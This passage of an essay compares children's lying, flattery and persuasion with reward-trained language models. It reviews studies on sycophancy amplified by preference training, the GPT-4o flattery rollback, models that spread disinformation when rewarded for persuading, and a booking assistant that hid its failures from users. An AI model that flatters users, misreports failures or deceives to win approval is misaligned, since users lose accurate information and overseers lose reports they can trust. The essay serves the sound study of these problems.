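Some lies help another person in a more practical way. Zhang and colleagues had 109 Chinese children play ten rounds of the hiding game on behalf of an absent child whom they knew only from a photograph. The absent child would get any prize that the experimenter failed to find, and the players would get nothing. On average, three-year-olds lied in 1.66 rounds, four-year-olds in 4.97 and five-year-olds in 6.70. Children who were better at understanding false beliefs and recognising other people's feelings lied more, after allowing for age.

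Children also lie more readily when the lie helps everyone involved. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 96 four- and five-year-olds the chance to mislead a partner of their own age. The children lied in an average of 2.67 rounds out of four when both players would win a prize, and in 2.04 when only the liar would. But when only the liar would win, a successful lie also made the partner lose a prize, so the difference may come more from reluctance to take something from another child than from eagerness to share a gain.

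Whether children lie to help someone also depends on what they stand to lose or gain. Thiede and colleagues describe an experiment by Nagar and others in which a player losing a game asked the child to say falsely that the player had won. Children did this more often for a sad player than for a neutral one, but only if they didn't lose a prize by doing so. *Who lies to protect another?* reports that 114 children aged four to seven were most likely to deceive someone to prevent a wrong when they also stood to gain a lot themselves. An observer who saw only the lie could easily mistake one motive for the other.

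### Modesty and the lies a culture approves

In China, adults may approve of a lie that makes the speaker look worse. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) cites earlier research in which Chinese children aged 7 to 11 sometimes denied their own good deeds to seem modest, and did so more as they got older. Schools teach modesty directly, and the official third-grade language textbook includes a parable about the trouble boasting causes.

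Ma and colleagues tested how far this approval goes with 97 Chinese children, mostly aged seven to nine, and 49 adults. They used two stories about a pair of pupils who had each got two out of four answers right. In one story, the pupils' classmates had done better, and one of the pair falsely claimed a perfect score. In the other, the classmates had done worse, and one of the pair falsely claimed to have got everything wrong.

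| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Would praise the honest pupil over the boastful liar | 99% | 88% |
| Would praise the honest pupil over the modest liar | 69% | 51% |
| Thought others would like the honest pupil more than the boastful liar | 99% | 82% |
| Thought others would like the honest pupil more than the modest liar | 64% | 37% |

People judged the modest lie much more leniently than the boast, though both were equally false. Recognising the lie as modest seems to matter, because participants who picked the liar as the more modest pupil (90% of adults but only 56% of children) had a weaker preference for the honest one. Overall, participants still saw the honest pupil as warmer and more competent, and would rather spend time with them.

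All the participants were Chinese, so this can't show that another culture would judge the same lie differently. Kang and colleagues review research that compares cultures more directly. Canadian children disapproved of lies that helped their group, whereas Chinese children aged 7, 9 and 11 valued such lies more, and increasingly so with age. What earns approval therefore varies from place to place, and a child who wants approval has to learn the local rules. A model trained for approval would likewise have to learn what its raters approve of.

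Together, the experiments predict that a learner rewarded for pleasing its listener will slant its answers towards what the listener likes to hear. It should do this more when the listener visibly wants a particular answer, and it may be perfectly accurate when nobody's feelings are involved.

### How training increases agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also examined existing comparisons of answers by human raters and found that the raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. This suggested that the raters' preferences were partly responsible for the sycophancy. In 2026 Shapira and colleagues explained when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic.

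It starts from their formula for the trained policy, given earlier, in which r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, or pressure. With only two kinds of answer, agreeing with a false claim and correcting it, the result is

P(agree after training) = p × exp(β × r₁) / [p × exp(β × r₁) + (1 − p) × exp(β × r₀)]

Here p is the probability that the original model agrees, r₁ is the reward for agreeing and r₀ is the reward for correcting.

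Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The original model agrees 40% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. At a pressure of 1, agreement has a weight of 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, and correction 0.6 × 1.65, or 0.99. Agreement therefore rises to 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.99), or 52%. The table also shows stronger pressures and a second model, which is accurate about capitals and initially agrees only 1% of the time.

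| Pressure (β) | Agreed 40% of the time at first | Agreed 1% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 83% | 7% |
| 8 | 97% | 36% |

At a pressure of 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4 in both models. This raises a 40% chance of agreement to about 83%, but a 1% chance to only about 7%. The same biased reward therefore increases agreement most, in percentage points, where the original model was unsure. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that the amplification almost disappears when a model is confident whatever the user believes.

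A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy by improving what the model knows before anyone rates it. But even at 7%, the second model agrees with the false claim seven times as often as before, and stronger pressure can still make agreement common.

### Why light training can look safe

Real answers vary more than this. One agreeing answer may be a curt "yes", while another congratulates the user on an original insight. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(β × r) among the original model's answers. Under weak pressure, this means sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, because the exponential gives them far more weight than the rest.

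The change in how often a model agrees can therefore reverse direction during training. For example, suppose a model agrees 40% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for every correction. Of its agreeing answers, 95% receive no reward, and the other 5% are charming and receive a reward of 3. Agreement receives much less reward on average, and at a pressure of 1 it falls to 32%. At a pressure of 2 it rises to 66%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are charming. A developer who checked only after light training would have concluded that the reward was making the model more honest.

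The reward model learns to favour agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, since comparing two agreeing answers can't teach it whether agreeing is better than correcting. Raters can teach it this preference without favouring one side of an argument. If they prefer an answer that supports a tax when the user likes the tax, and one that attacks it when the user doesn't, the reward model can learn that agreement is good in general. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users would not prevent this.

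Raters might prefer agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if shared mistakes matter much, a chatbot will become more sycophantic when the person who asks a question also rates the answer. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably mark down a correction, whereas an independent rater might know the correction is right.

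*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress may also bias raters by changing which answers they prefer. If many raters work in the same conditions, their preferences could all shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings wouldn't average the shift away. Nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### What the reward models preferred

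Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions from public tests and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. In other conversations, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models.

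On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, which is a lot for questions with a known correct answer. The reward models still scored corrections higher on most prompts, so they hadn't simply learned to always reward agreement. Agreeing answers came out ahead slightly more often when the user challenged an answer than when the user tentatively suggested one.

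The next experiment increased the pressure without any retraining. The researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction.

The researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model, so the result shows that the preference carried over to new answers. It was not inevitable, even though the same kind of score both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The researchers also compared one model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards. That comparison is closer to commercial practice but is weaker evidence for the theory, because RLHF changes many things at once. The companies' own reward models are mostly private, so the 30% to 40% figure may not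 apply to them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a May report on the failure, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought the added reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

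A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.6 points higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, the honest answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, even though the raters' and users' preferences are the same as before.

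OpenAI's checks before release were not much help. Its automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but users' approval won't reveal that a model pleases people too much. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

The episode fits the conjecture that feedback is more biased when users rate answers to their own questions, but it can't confirm this because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with independent raters. It does suggest that what happened in the experiment, where a booking assistant and a chatbot therapist learned to please simulated users, can also happen with real users.

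### What flattery does to users

A white lie about a drawing usually does little harm, but flattering advice about a quarrel can affect what someone does next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

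They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes the problem hard to fix with more feedback, because a developer who used these ratings as a reward would train the model to do more of what made its users worse at settling their quarrels. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so it is less certain how many relationships suffered.

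### Penalising agreement

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the Sydney example, this penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that agreement had. Both answers then earn 0.5, and the model still agrees 40% of the time, however strong the pressure.

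So the penalty keeps training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't reduce what was already there. To bring agreement down to 10% at a pressure of 4, the developer would need a penalty of about 0.95. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would also be impractical, so the proposal is to use a single penalty for all false claims, which would be too harsh for some prompts and too mild for others.

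They derived this penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy when choosing among several answers. No one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

The penalty also requires a way to detect agreement and, during training, a way to identify which claims are false. "Yes, Sydney is the capital" is easy to catch. An answer that discusses Sydney's importance at length and never mentions Canberra is harder to catch, and a model trained with this penalty may learn to write more such answers. Williams's booking assistant got round its filter in much the same way. A model that agrees less also doesn't always correct users more often, as the failed attempt to inoculate models against users' mistakes in maths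 showed.

The children who encouraged the sad artist without praising her drawing suggest a more useful target for training. A developer could reward answers that are both accurate and considerate, and have raters score each quality separately so that warmth couldn't make up for a false statement. For example, a model could tell a poet that her second verse is weak but her last line is worth building on, which would give her some comfort and still help her improve the poem.

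### Kindness, self-interest or habit

Sycophancy can look like kindness, particularly when the user is upset. But a user who says "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" isn't sad and would be better off with the right answer. A model that just agrees is less kind than the older children in Sun's study, who mostly stopped praising bad paintings when honesty could help the artist.

Self-interest fits the training better. Like a child who flatters a teacher, the model is rewarded when people like what it says, and Williams's chatbot therapist learned which users would approve of bad advice. After release, however, a thumbs-up doesn't benefit the model in any obvious way, and its weights may never change again. It may agree out of habit, because agreeing earned high scores in training. Shapira's formula doesn't assume anything beyond such a habit, since it applies to any rewarded feature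 of an answer, including its length. Sun and colleagues raise the same possibility about children, who may follow a simple script of being nice to sad people without thinking much about how they feel.

These explanations make different predictions, and the drawing experiments show how to test them on a model. A researcher could give the model a weak poem by a nervous user and change one fact at a time.

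| Change | Kindness | Seeking approval | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poet can still revise the poem before a competition | More criticism | Same praise | Same praise |
| The poet has no way to rate the answer or come back | Same praise | Less praise | Same praise |

Mentioning a revision might sound like a request for criticism, so some of the poets should say they have already submitted the poem and can't change it. The researcher should also have the model mark the same poem presented as a stranger's work, to find out whether the model rates it as weak. Without that check, praise might only mean that the model judges poetry badly.

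## From crying and tantrums to argument: how children learn to persuade

Children also try to change what other people do, starting long before they can flatter anyone. A newborn cries because she is hungry or cold, and someone comes. If being picked up reinforces crying, she should cry more often, even when little is wrong. Crying would then be her first way to influence people, and she could use it without knowing anything about her parents' minds.

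### A bedtime tantrum and its return

Carl Williams's *The elimination of tantrum behavior by extinction procedures* (1959) describes a boy of 21 months who had learned to keep adults in his bedroom. St. Cloud State University's *Behavioral Principles* retells the case. The boy's parents and an aunt took turns putting him to bed. He screamed if whoever was with him left while he was awake, and if they began to read, he cried until they put the book down. Bedtime took between half an hour and two hours.

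The adults then started putting him to bed calmly, closing the door and not going back. He screamed for 45 minutes the first time and not at all the second, perhaps because he was exhausted. He cried again at later bedtimes, but by the tenth he smiled as they left. About a week later he screamed when his aunt put him to bed, and she went back and stayed until he fell asleep. The tantrums returned, and the family had to ignore them again for about as long as before. The parents reported no more bedtime tantrums over the next two years.

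A single case usually proves little, because toddlers grow out of many habits. This one is more convincing because the tantrums stopped when the attention stopped, returned after the aunt's one evening of attention undid more than a week of progress, and then stopped again. Later research on groups of children supports the same conclusion. The review *Behavioral treatment of bedtime problems and night wakings* found strong support for unmodified extinction, in which parents ignore the crying completely.

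### Whether comforting a baby makes it cry more

Babies are a harder case, because they often cry for something they need. In *Responsiveness to infant crying*, Hubbard and van IJzendoorn describe a 1967 experiment by Barbara Etzel and Jacob Gewirtz with two babies, aged 6 and 20 weeks, who cried a great deal. An experimenter stopped responding to the crying and rewarded eye contact and smiling instead. The crying declined, but because both changes were made at once, the experiment can't show which did more to reduce it.

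Larson and Ayllon (1990), in *The Effects of Contingent Music and Differential Reinforcement on Infantile Colic*, tried a similar combination on eight babies aged three to seven weeks who had colic, long bouts of crying with no known cause. At first most of them cried in 70% to 80% of the two-minute intervals that observers recorded at home. Playing music at random times made no lasting difference. The parents then played music and gave affection only after the baby had been quiet and alert for half a minute. When the crying started, they turned off the music and checked whether the baby needed feeding, burping or changing. If the baby kept crying, they put it in a carrier away from them for three to five minutes.

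Crying fell by at least three-quarters on average. It rose again when the parents went back to their old routine and fell when they resumed the treatment, so the babies weren't just growing out of colic. The parents still responded to real needs during the treatment, so the results don't show what happens to babies whose parents ignore those needs.

A 1984 study by Taubman found the opposite. Some parents let their colicky baby cry for up to half an hour before trying to calm it, while others tried never to let it cry. Within a week, the second group's babies cried less, while the first group's cried as much as before. Larson and Ayllon object that picking a baby up after half an hour rewards it for crying a long time, and that Taubman relied on parents' reports. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't explain why the babies who got the most attention improved. Feeding a hungry baby removes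 its reason for crying, which could outweigh any reinforcement.

In the best-known study on this side, *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness*, Bell and Ainsworth (1972) followed 26 Baltimore mothers and their babies through the first year, with home visits of about four hours every three weeks. They concluded that babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less. They argued that a baby cries to bring a protector close and has no reason to continue once she arrives. A baby who can rely on her coming therefore doesn't need to cry over every small discomfort.

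This was welcome news for parents who had heard that comforting a baby would spoil it, and a leading Dutch parenting magazine repeated it for years. But in 1977 Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd pointed out a flaw in the statistics. Bell and Ainsworth had measured unresponsiveness by how long a baby cried without a response. Suppose two mothers each ignore half of their babies' crying. If one baby cries for ten minutes an hour and the other for four, the first mother appears much less responsive, because she ignores five minutes of crying and the second ignores two. If her baby is still crying more three months later, her earlier delays will seem to have caused it.

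Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn, in *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?*, tested this objection with 50 Dutch families. They visited each family 12 times over nine months and recorded the crying with a wireless microphone. As in the Baltimore study, mothers who ignored more minutes of crying in the first three months had babies who cried longer in the next three, with a correlation of 0.53.

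But ignored minutes and crying in the first period had a correlation of 0.81, and crying in the first period correlated at 0.64 with crying in the second. If the mothers' delays had no influence of their own, we would expect a correlation of about 0.81 × 0.64, or 0.52, between those delays and later crying. Removing the effect of earlier crying gives

(0.53 − 0.81 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.81²) × (1 − 0.64²)) ≈ 0.03

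so almost nothing is left of the original finding.

Measuring the share of crying that a mother ignored, instead of the number of minutes, avoids most of the problem. On this measure, when mothers ignored more crying in the first three months, their babies' crying then fell further, though the effect was modest. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn also found that these babies cried less often in the next three months. This supports Gewirtz, but the mothers chose which cries to ignore. A mother who can hear that her baby is only grumbling may leave him alone, and a baby who mostly grumbles might have stopped sooner anyway.

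Other studies also conflict. In one that Hubbard and van IJzendoorn cite, Bedouin babies whose mothers carried them constantly and responded to every whimper fussed more often than other babies. In another, with very irritable babies from poor families, more responsive care seemed to reduce crying. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn suggest that parents may reinforce mild fussing by responding to it, whereas cries of real distress need a prompt response. This would explain much of the conflicting evidence, but they acknowledge that testing it requires an experiment that treats the two kinds of cry separately.

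### How parent and child train each other

Part of the difficulty is that babies and caregivers influence each other's behaviour. Witts et al. (2023) therefore call for studies that give equal attention to both. Gerald Patterson, an American psychologist who studied aggressive children, had built a theory on this idea in his 1982 book *Coercive Family Process*. The theory explains how a family can end up having daily shouting matches that nobody wants.

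| What happens | What it reinforces |
|---|---|
| A mother tells her son to put his tablet away, and he whines | Nothing yet |
| She repeats it more sharply, and he shouts and throws a cushion | Nothing yet |
| She gives up, so the unwelcome demand stops | His shouting |
| He calms down, so the unpleasant noise stops | Her giving up |

When a mother gives in to her son's shouting and he stops, both get immediate relief from something unpleasant, which is negative reinforcement. The next time, he is more likely to shout and she is more likely to give in. He may also skip the whining, because it failed and shouting worked. If she sometimes shouts back until he obeys, his silence reinforces her shouting too. She may give in even when she knows it will make tomorrow worse, because the relief is immediate.

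In *Individual differences in social aggression* (1995), James Snyder and Patterson observed conflicts between mothers and children at home to test whether reinforcement explains which tactics a child uses. If it does, a child should use each tactic roughly in proportion to its share of their successes. A girl who wins three arguments by whining for every one she wins by asking politely should whine about three-quarters of the time.

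The children tended to favour the tactics that had most reliably ended conflicts with their own mothers. To explain why one child was more aggressive than another, Snyder and Patterson also had to account for how often conflicts broke out in each family. A boy who wins half of his conflicts by hitting will hit far more often in a home with ten conflicts a day than in a home with one.

Observation alone cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that mothers give in more to children who are already hard to stop. The case of the boy at bedtime helps address this because the adults deliberately changed the consequence and his behaviour then changed. Together, these studies are good evidence that children come to use the tactics that work. None of the tactics had to be dishonest, since a boy can learn from the success of a tantrum whether his rage is real or acted.

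### From asking to arguing

Talking gives children many more ways to influence people, but young children often use it much as they used crying. They ask for a biscuit, ask again more loudly, and add "please". To persuade more effectively, a child has to consider why the other person is refusing.

In *I can talk you into it* (2013), Virginia Slaughter, Candida Peterson and Chris Moore had children aged three to eight try to persuade a puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet refused up to three times and gave a belief as its reason each time, so the child needed a new argument. Plain orders and begging didn't count as arguments. Children who did better on false-belief tasks produced more kinds of argument, such as offering a reward, eating some broccoli themselves or encouraging the puppet to think about it differently.

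Karen Bartsch and her colleagues studied whether children choose arguments to fit what the listener believes. For example, if a girl won't stroke a rabbit because she thinks it bites, telling her that it is gentle addresses her worry, but telling her that it is soft does not. In a 2000 study with Kamala London, children chose which argument a character should use to persuade a parent to buy a pet or a toy. A 2007 study presented children aged three to seven with a character who refused to do something because of a stated belief. In both studies, children who better understood other minds were better at choosing an argument that took account of the listener's belief.

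*Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reviews these studies and several with older children. In one, children aged 6 to 12 tried to persuade their mother to buy a cat, or an experimenter to lend them an iPhone. Those with better theory of mind gave more reasons that addressed the adult's concerns, such as promising to be careful with the phone. In another, children aged 5 to 7 offered more arguments to an adult than to a child their own age.

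In some of these arguments, children already try to manage how things appear to others. One child in Bartsch's research planned to say that he wanted broccoli to make other people think it was delicious. Whether this is a lie depends on whether he liked broccoli, and researchers who study persuasion mostly don't ask whether children mean what they say.

### The last slice of cake

Barajas and colleagues gave their own task to 143 Spanish schoolchildren. Each child imagined being at a friend's birthday party, having already eaten one slice of a favourite cake, and seeing one slice left. The experimenter played the friend's mother and asked the child for up to three arguments for getting that last slice. A child got a point for each different argument and up to four more for the quality of the best one.

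| What the child says | Focus | Quality points |
|---|---|---|
| "I would not tell her anything" | No attempt to persuade | 0 |
| "Please, can you give it to me?" | Request only | 0.5 |
| "My mother is not going to serve dinner for me" | Child's own material need | 2 |
| "It is the cake that I like the most" | Child's own feelings | 3 |
| "You will have to throw it away" if nobody eats it | Listener's material concern | 3 |
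| "You are an excellent cook" | Listener's feelings | 4 |

The children found this surprisingly hard. On average, they produced 1.27 different arguments out of a possible three, and their best argument earned 1.86 points. Age was almost unrelated to total score (correlation 0.05), although an earlier study found that arguments focused on the listener become more common as children grow older.

Children's understanding of emotions predicted their persuasion better than their understanding of other people's beliefs did. In one of the two emotion tasks, children had to say how someone would feel on receiving a medicine box if that person didn't know it contained sweets. In the other, they had to recognise that a boy might hide his sadness from classmates who had mocked him. Scores on these tasks had a correlation of 0.32 with persuasion, accounting for about a tenth of the differences in persuasion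 between children. The correlation for scores on the belief tasks was 0.08.

Barajas and colleagues also report that each extra point for understanding emotions went with 0.88 more points for persuasion, after allowing for age and understanding of beliefs. That figure can't be right, because the persuasion score is the sum of the points for variety and quality, and their separate analyses of these give increases of 0.18 and 0.28, which add up to 0.46. The effect is still statistically significant, but only about half as large as reported.

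Some of the remaining association may arise because talkative children score higher on both sets of tasks. Both gave extra points for what children said, beyond those for the right answer, and the analysis didn't adjust for language ability. It's also uncertain whether understanding emotions matters more than understanding beliefs. A study of 8- to 11-year-olds that used different stories found the reverse, with understanding beliefs predicting arguments focused on the listener. Barajas and colleagues suggest that their belief tasks were too easy to reveal differences among older children.

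The points also depend on the type of argument, not on whether it is true. Barajas and colleagues adapted the task from a story in which a boy falsely tells a school cook that he will get no dinner at home, to get more sausages. A child who invents a missed dinner earns as many points as one who really will miss dinner, and a child who praises a dry cake gets full marks. The experiment also didn't test which arguments would persuade a real mother. It shows that some children are better than others at imagining a listener's reasons, an ability they could use honestly or dishonestly.

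### Rewarding a model for changing minds

The evidence from tantrums and family conflicts predicts that a learner rewarded for influencing people will adopt whatever tactics work, honest or not. If false arguments work at least as well as true ones and are easier to find, the learner should become less accurate even though nobody has rewarded lying.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues provided the largest test so far in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured how far the model had moved them by comparing them with people who had not discussed the issue. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims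 the models made.

One way to make the models more persuasive was to train a second model to predict how convincing a reply would be. The chatbot wrote several possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted score. As in Shapira's experiment, the chatbot itself did not change. Training for persuasion increased the change in people's opinions by as much as 51%. With this method, a small open model could be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

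The instructions mattered too. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several strategies that experts recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or first asking about their experiences. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Conversations with more checkable claims generally changed people's minds more.

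Models' claims were less likely to be true when they were told to pack in information. In one experiment, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. When the researchers combined everything that made a model persuasive, it moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

This partly fits the prediction. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but the false claims themselves don't seem to have made them persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because models soon run out of solid evidence and keep making claims. People may also be persuaded by a long list of facts without checking them. That would fit Akbulut's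 finding that models that used more manipulative tactics did not consistently change more minds.

We also can't call all of these false claims lies, because nobody asked the models the same questions neutrally, as KnownLieBench does, to check whether they could answer correctly. Some of the claims may be hallucinations that became more frequent because the models were making more claims.

*Moloch's Bargain*, which Batu El and James Zou published in October 2025, is closer to the hiding game. They trained two small models, each with about eight billion weights, to win over an audience. The models wrote competing versions of sales pitches, election speeches or social media posts. Simulated people chose between the versions, and the training favoured the ones they picked.

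| What the model wrote | Gain after training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 6.3% more sales | 14% more deceptive marketing |
| Election speeches | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative increases, so the last figure could reflect a rise from a low starting point. The audience was also simulated by a language model, and real customers might notice exaggerations that it missed. But the models were given the product's description when they wrote a sales pitch, so a feature they invented is easier to call deception than a wrong statistic about pensions. The problem appeared even when El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, so the instruction was not enough to counter a reward for winning.

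Work from 2026 suggests that honesty hampers a persuader most when the case is false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was about as good at strengthening their belief as at weakening it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies.

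A model rewarded for persuading gains little from making things up when the truth already favours its side. Training it to sell a mediocre product creates a stronger incentive to deceive than training it the same way to promote an effective vaccine. The evidence from childhood should therefore lead us to predict only that a learner adopts what works for the case it has to make, and that dishonesty spreads where honest arguments are weak and the listener can't easily check the claims.

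### Fitting the argument to the listener

Children learn to argue gradually, so parents can see each new tactic appear and have years to respond to it. A language model already has the methods of sermons, sales scripts and campaign speeches from its pretraining text, and a single training run that rewards persuasion can change how often it uses them.

Children and models also seem to improve at persuasion in different ways. Skilled children fit their arguments to the listener. In Hackenburg's experiments, giving the models personal information about the listener increased their effect by less than one point on average, while adding facts helped much more. A model that can produce 20 claims about tax policy in ten minutes, which no child and few adults could do, may have less need to work out what a particular listener believes. It can still learn to do so if the reward depends on it, as did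 the chatbot that nudged only its most dependent users towards harmful acts.

Children also usually have to live with the people they persuade. A boy who gets the last slice of cake by falsely claiming he missed dinner may be in trouble when his friend's mother mentions it to his mother. In the model experiments, the score depended on what people thought or chose straight away, so it didn't drop if someone discovered a week later that the model's claim was false.

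Researchers could score one model on people's opinions immediately after a conversation and another on their opinions a week later, after they had seen a fact-check of its claims. If the models learn whatever raises their scores, the second should become more accurate than the first. Children could play a similar game with two puppets, one that forgets every conversation and one that finds out when a child has misled it and refuses to listen next time. By the same reasoning, children should gradually argue more honestly with the second puppet.

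## What the experiments share, and where children and models differ

Predictions that depend only on which behaviour is rewarded have mostly been correct for models. Predictions that depend on how a learner understands another person have been correct less often, and nobody has run the matching experiment for some of them. In the table, "matches" means only that behaviour changed in the same direction.

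| Children | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest three-year-olds began to lie after lessons about beliefs, but extra skill predicted little once children had the basics | Some models lied readily on instruction but seldom for a business goal, while others lied for it in half of their conversations | Partly matches |
| Most children under three learned to mislead an adult within ten days of winning and losing treats | A booking assistant learned from users' ratings to hide its failures | Matches, with simulated users |
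| Pupils at a school that beat children were better at hiding a lie | After a filter removed its false claims, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking | Matches, but the child evidence is weak |
| More children confessed when an adult said that peeking didn't matter and that honesty would please her | A model that could keep its reward after confessing usually admitted its failures | Matches |
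| Permission to lie in a game led to slightly fewer lies | Permission to cheat didn't stop models from cheating, though they often behaved better elsewhere | Fails for the permitted act; untested in children elsewhere |
| Children were more honest a few minutes after a story about someone who gained by confessing | Documents about well-behaved AIs had little lasting effect alone, and more when example conversations followed | Partly matches |
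| Seven-year-olds all said they would own up, and most of those who had peeked then lied | A model's approving words about reward hacking wrongly suggested that it would behave well elsewhere | Matches loosely |
| Older children cheated and lied more after an adult had lied to them | No matching experiment | Untested |
| From about four, many children praised a drawing more when the artist was listening | Training on people's preferences increased agreement with users' mistakes | Matches |
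| Older children mostly stopped praising a bad painting when criticism could help the artist | No matching experiment | Untested |
| Children favoured the tactics that had ended conflicts with their mothers | Models trained to win over an audience made more false claims | Matches |
| Children who understood other minds better fitted their arguments to the listener | Supplying facts helped models persuade far more than knowing about the listener did | Fails |

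### What usually comes before deception

Deception usually increased in these experiments when the learner gained by it, had a chance to try it, had the skill for it and faced a listener who couldn't check the claim. The hiding game met all four conditions once a child realised that the adult didn't know where the treat was. The booking assistant's conversations also met them, because its users couldn't see the error message.

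If any of these is missing, deception may not appear. The three-year-olds in Ding's study, for example, kept telling the truth and losing until they had learned about beliefs.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites earlier research in which more capable language models were more effective deceivers in a game like Mafia, where some players have to avoid discovery. Similarly, older children are better than younger ones at keeping a lie going.

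A listener who can check what they are told affects children and models differently. A child usually gets her reward from the person she deceives, so an adult who sees through the lie also withholds the reward. With a model, the person who hears the lie may not be the one who scores it. A user who spots the lie protects himself, but the model changes only if the lie also lowers its score. KnownLieBench's agents lied about as often to suspicious customers as to trusting ones, and no customer had any influence on their training. The booking assistant, however, stopped learning to invent bookings once a filter removed the conversations in which it had done so from its training data.

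Learners may not deceive even when they have an incentive to. Some models never lied for the business goal, and children often tell the truth even when a lie would win them a prize and nobody could find out.

### Children who give up a prize to stay honest

The peeking game can't show whether children dislike lying for its own sake, because a child who confesses may only be afraid of being caught lying. *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty* (He and Qin, 2020) describes a game in which lying earned a reward, harmed nobody and couldn't be detected, and no adult had said what was right.

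Researchers tested 225 children aged three to eight in Singapore. Each child drew a ball from a closed box that held equal numbers of red and blue balls, and told an experimenter behind a screen which colour it was. Red earned a sweet, a biscuit or a sticker, and blue earned nothing. The child then put the ball back and drew again, for ten draws in all.

Honest children would have reported red about half the time, but these children reported it 71% of the time. They had a reason to lie only when the ball was blue, so the share of those chances that they took was

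(71 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 42%

and they gave up the prize more often than they lied for it. Only 18.7% of the children reported red every time.

Caution could produce the same figures, because ten reds in a row look suspicious and a clever liar would admit to a few blues. That seems too subtle for most three-year-olds, but a lack of skill may have kept them honest, since many children of that age fail to mislead an adult even when they keep losing treats. However, the three- and four-year-olds reported 7.25 reds on average and the seven- and eight-year-olds 7.10, whereas the youngest should have reported fewer than the oldest if they lacked the skill to lie. Some of the youngest may have just named the colour they wanted.

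A small change of wording gives better evidence that the children disliked lying. About half of them had to say "I got a red ball" instead of "red ball", which changed neither the prize nor the risk. Those children reported 6.8 reds on average, compared with 7.4 for the others, and 11.7% of them reported red every time, compared with 25.4% of the others.

Many of the children must have lied about some blue balls but not others, because those who reported fewer than ten reds still averaged about 6.4. If each child's dislike of lying were fixed, she would have lied about every blue ball or none. The children also lied more as the game went on. On the last draw 76.9% reported red, which means that they were lying about more than half of the blue balls by then. He and Qin suggest that the children had come to understand the benefit better, had become more tempted after winning, or had got used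 to lying. A dislike of lying may therefore slow down learning to lie for a reward without stopping it.

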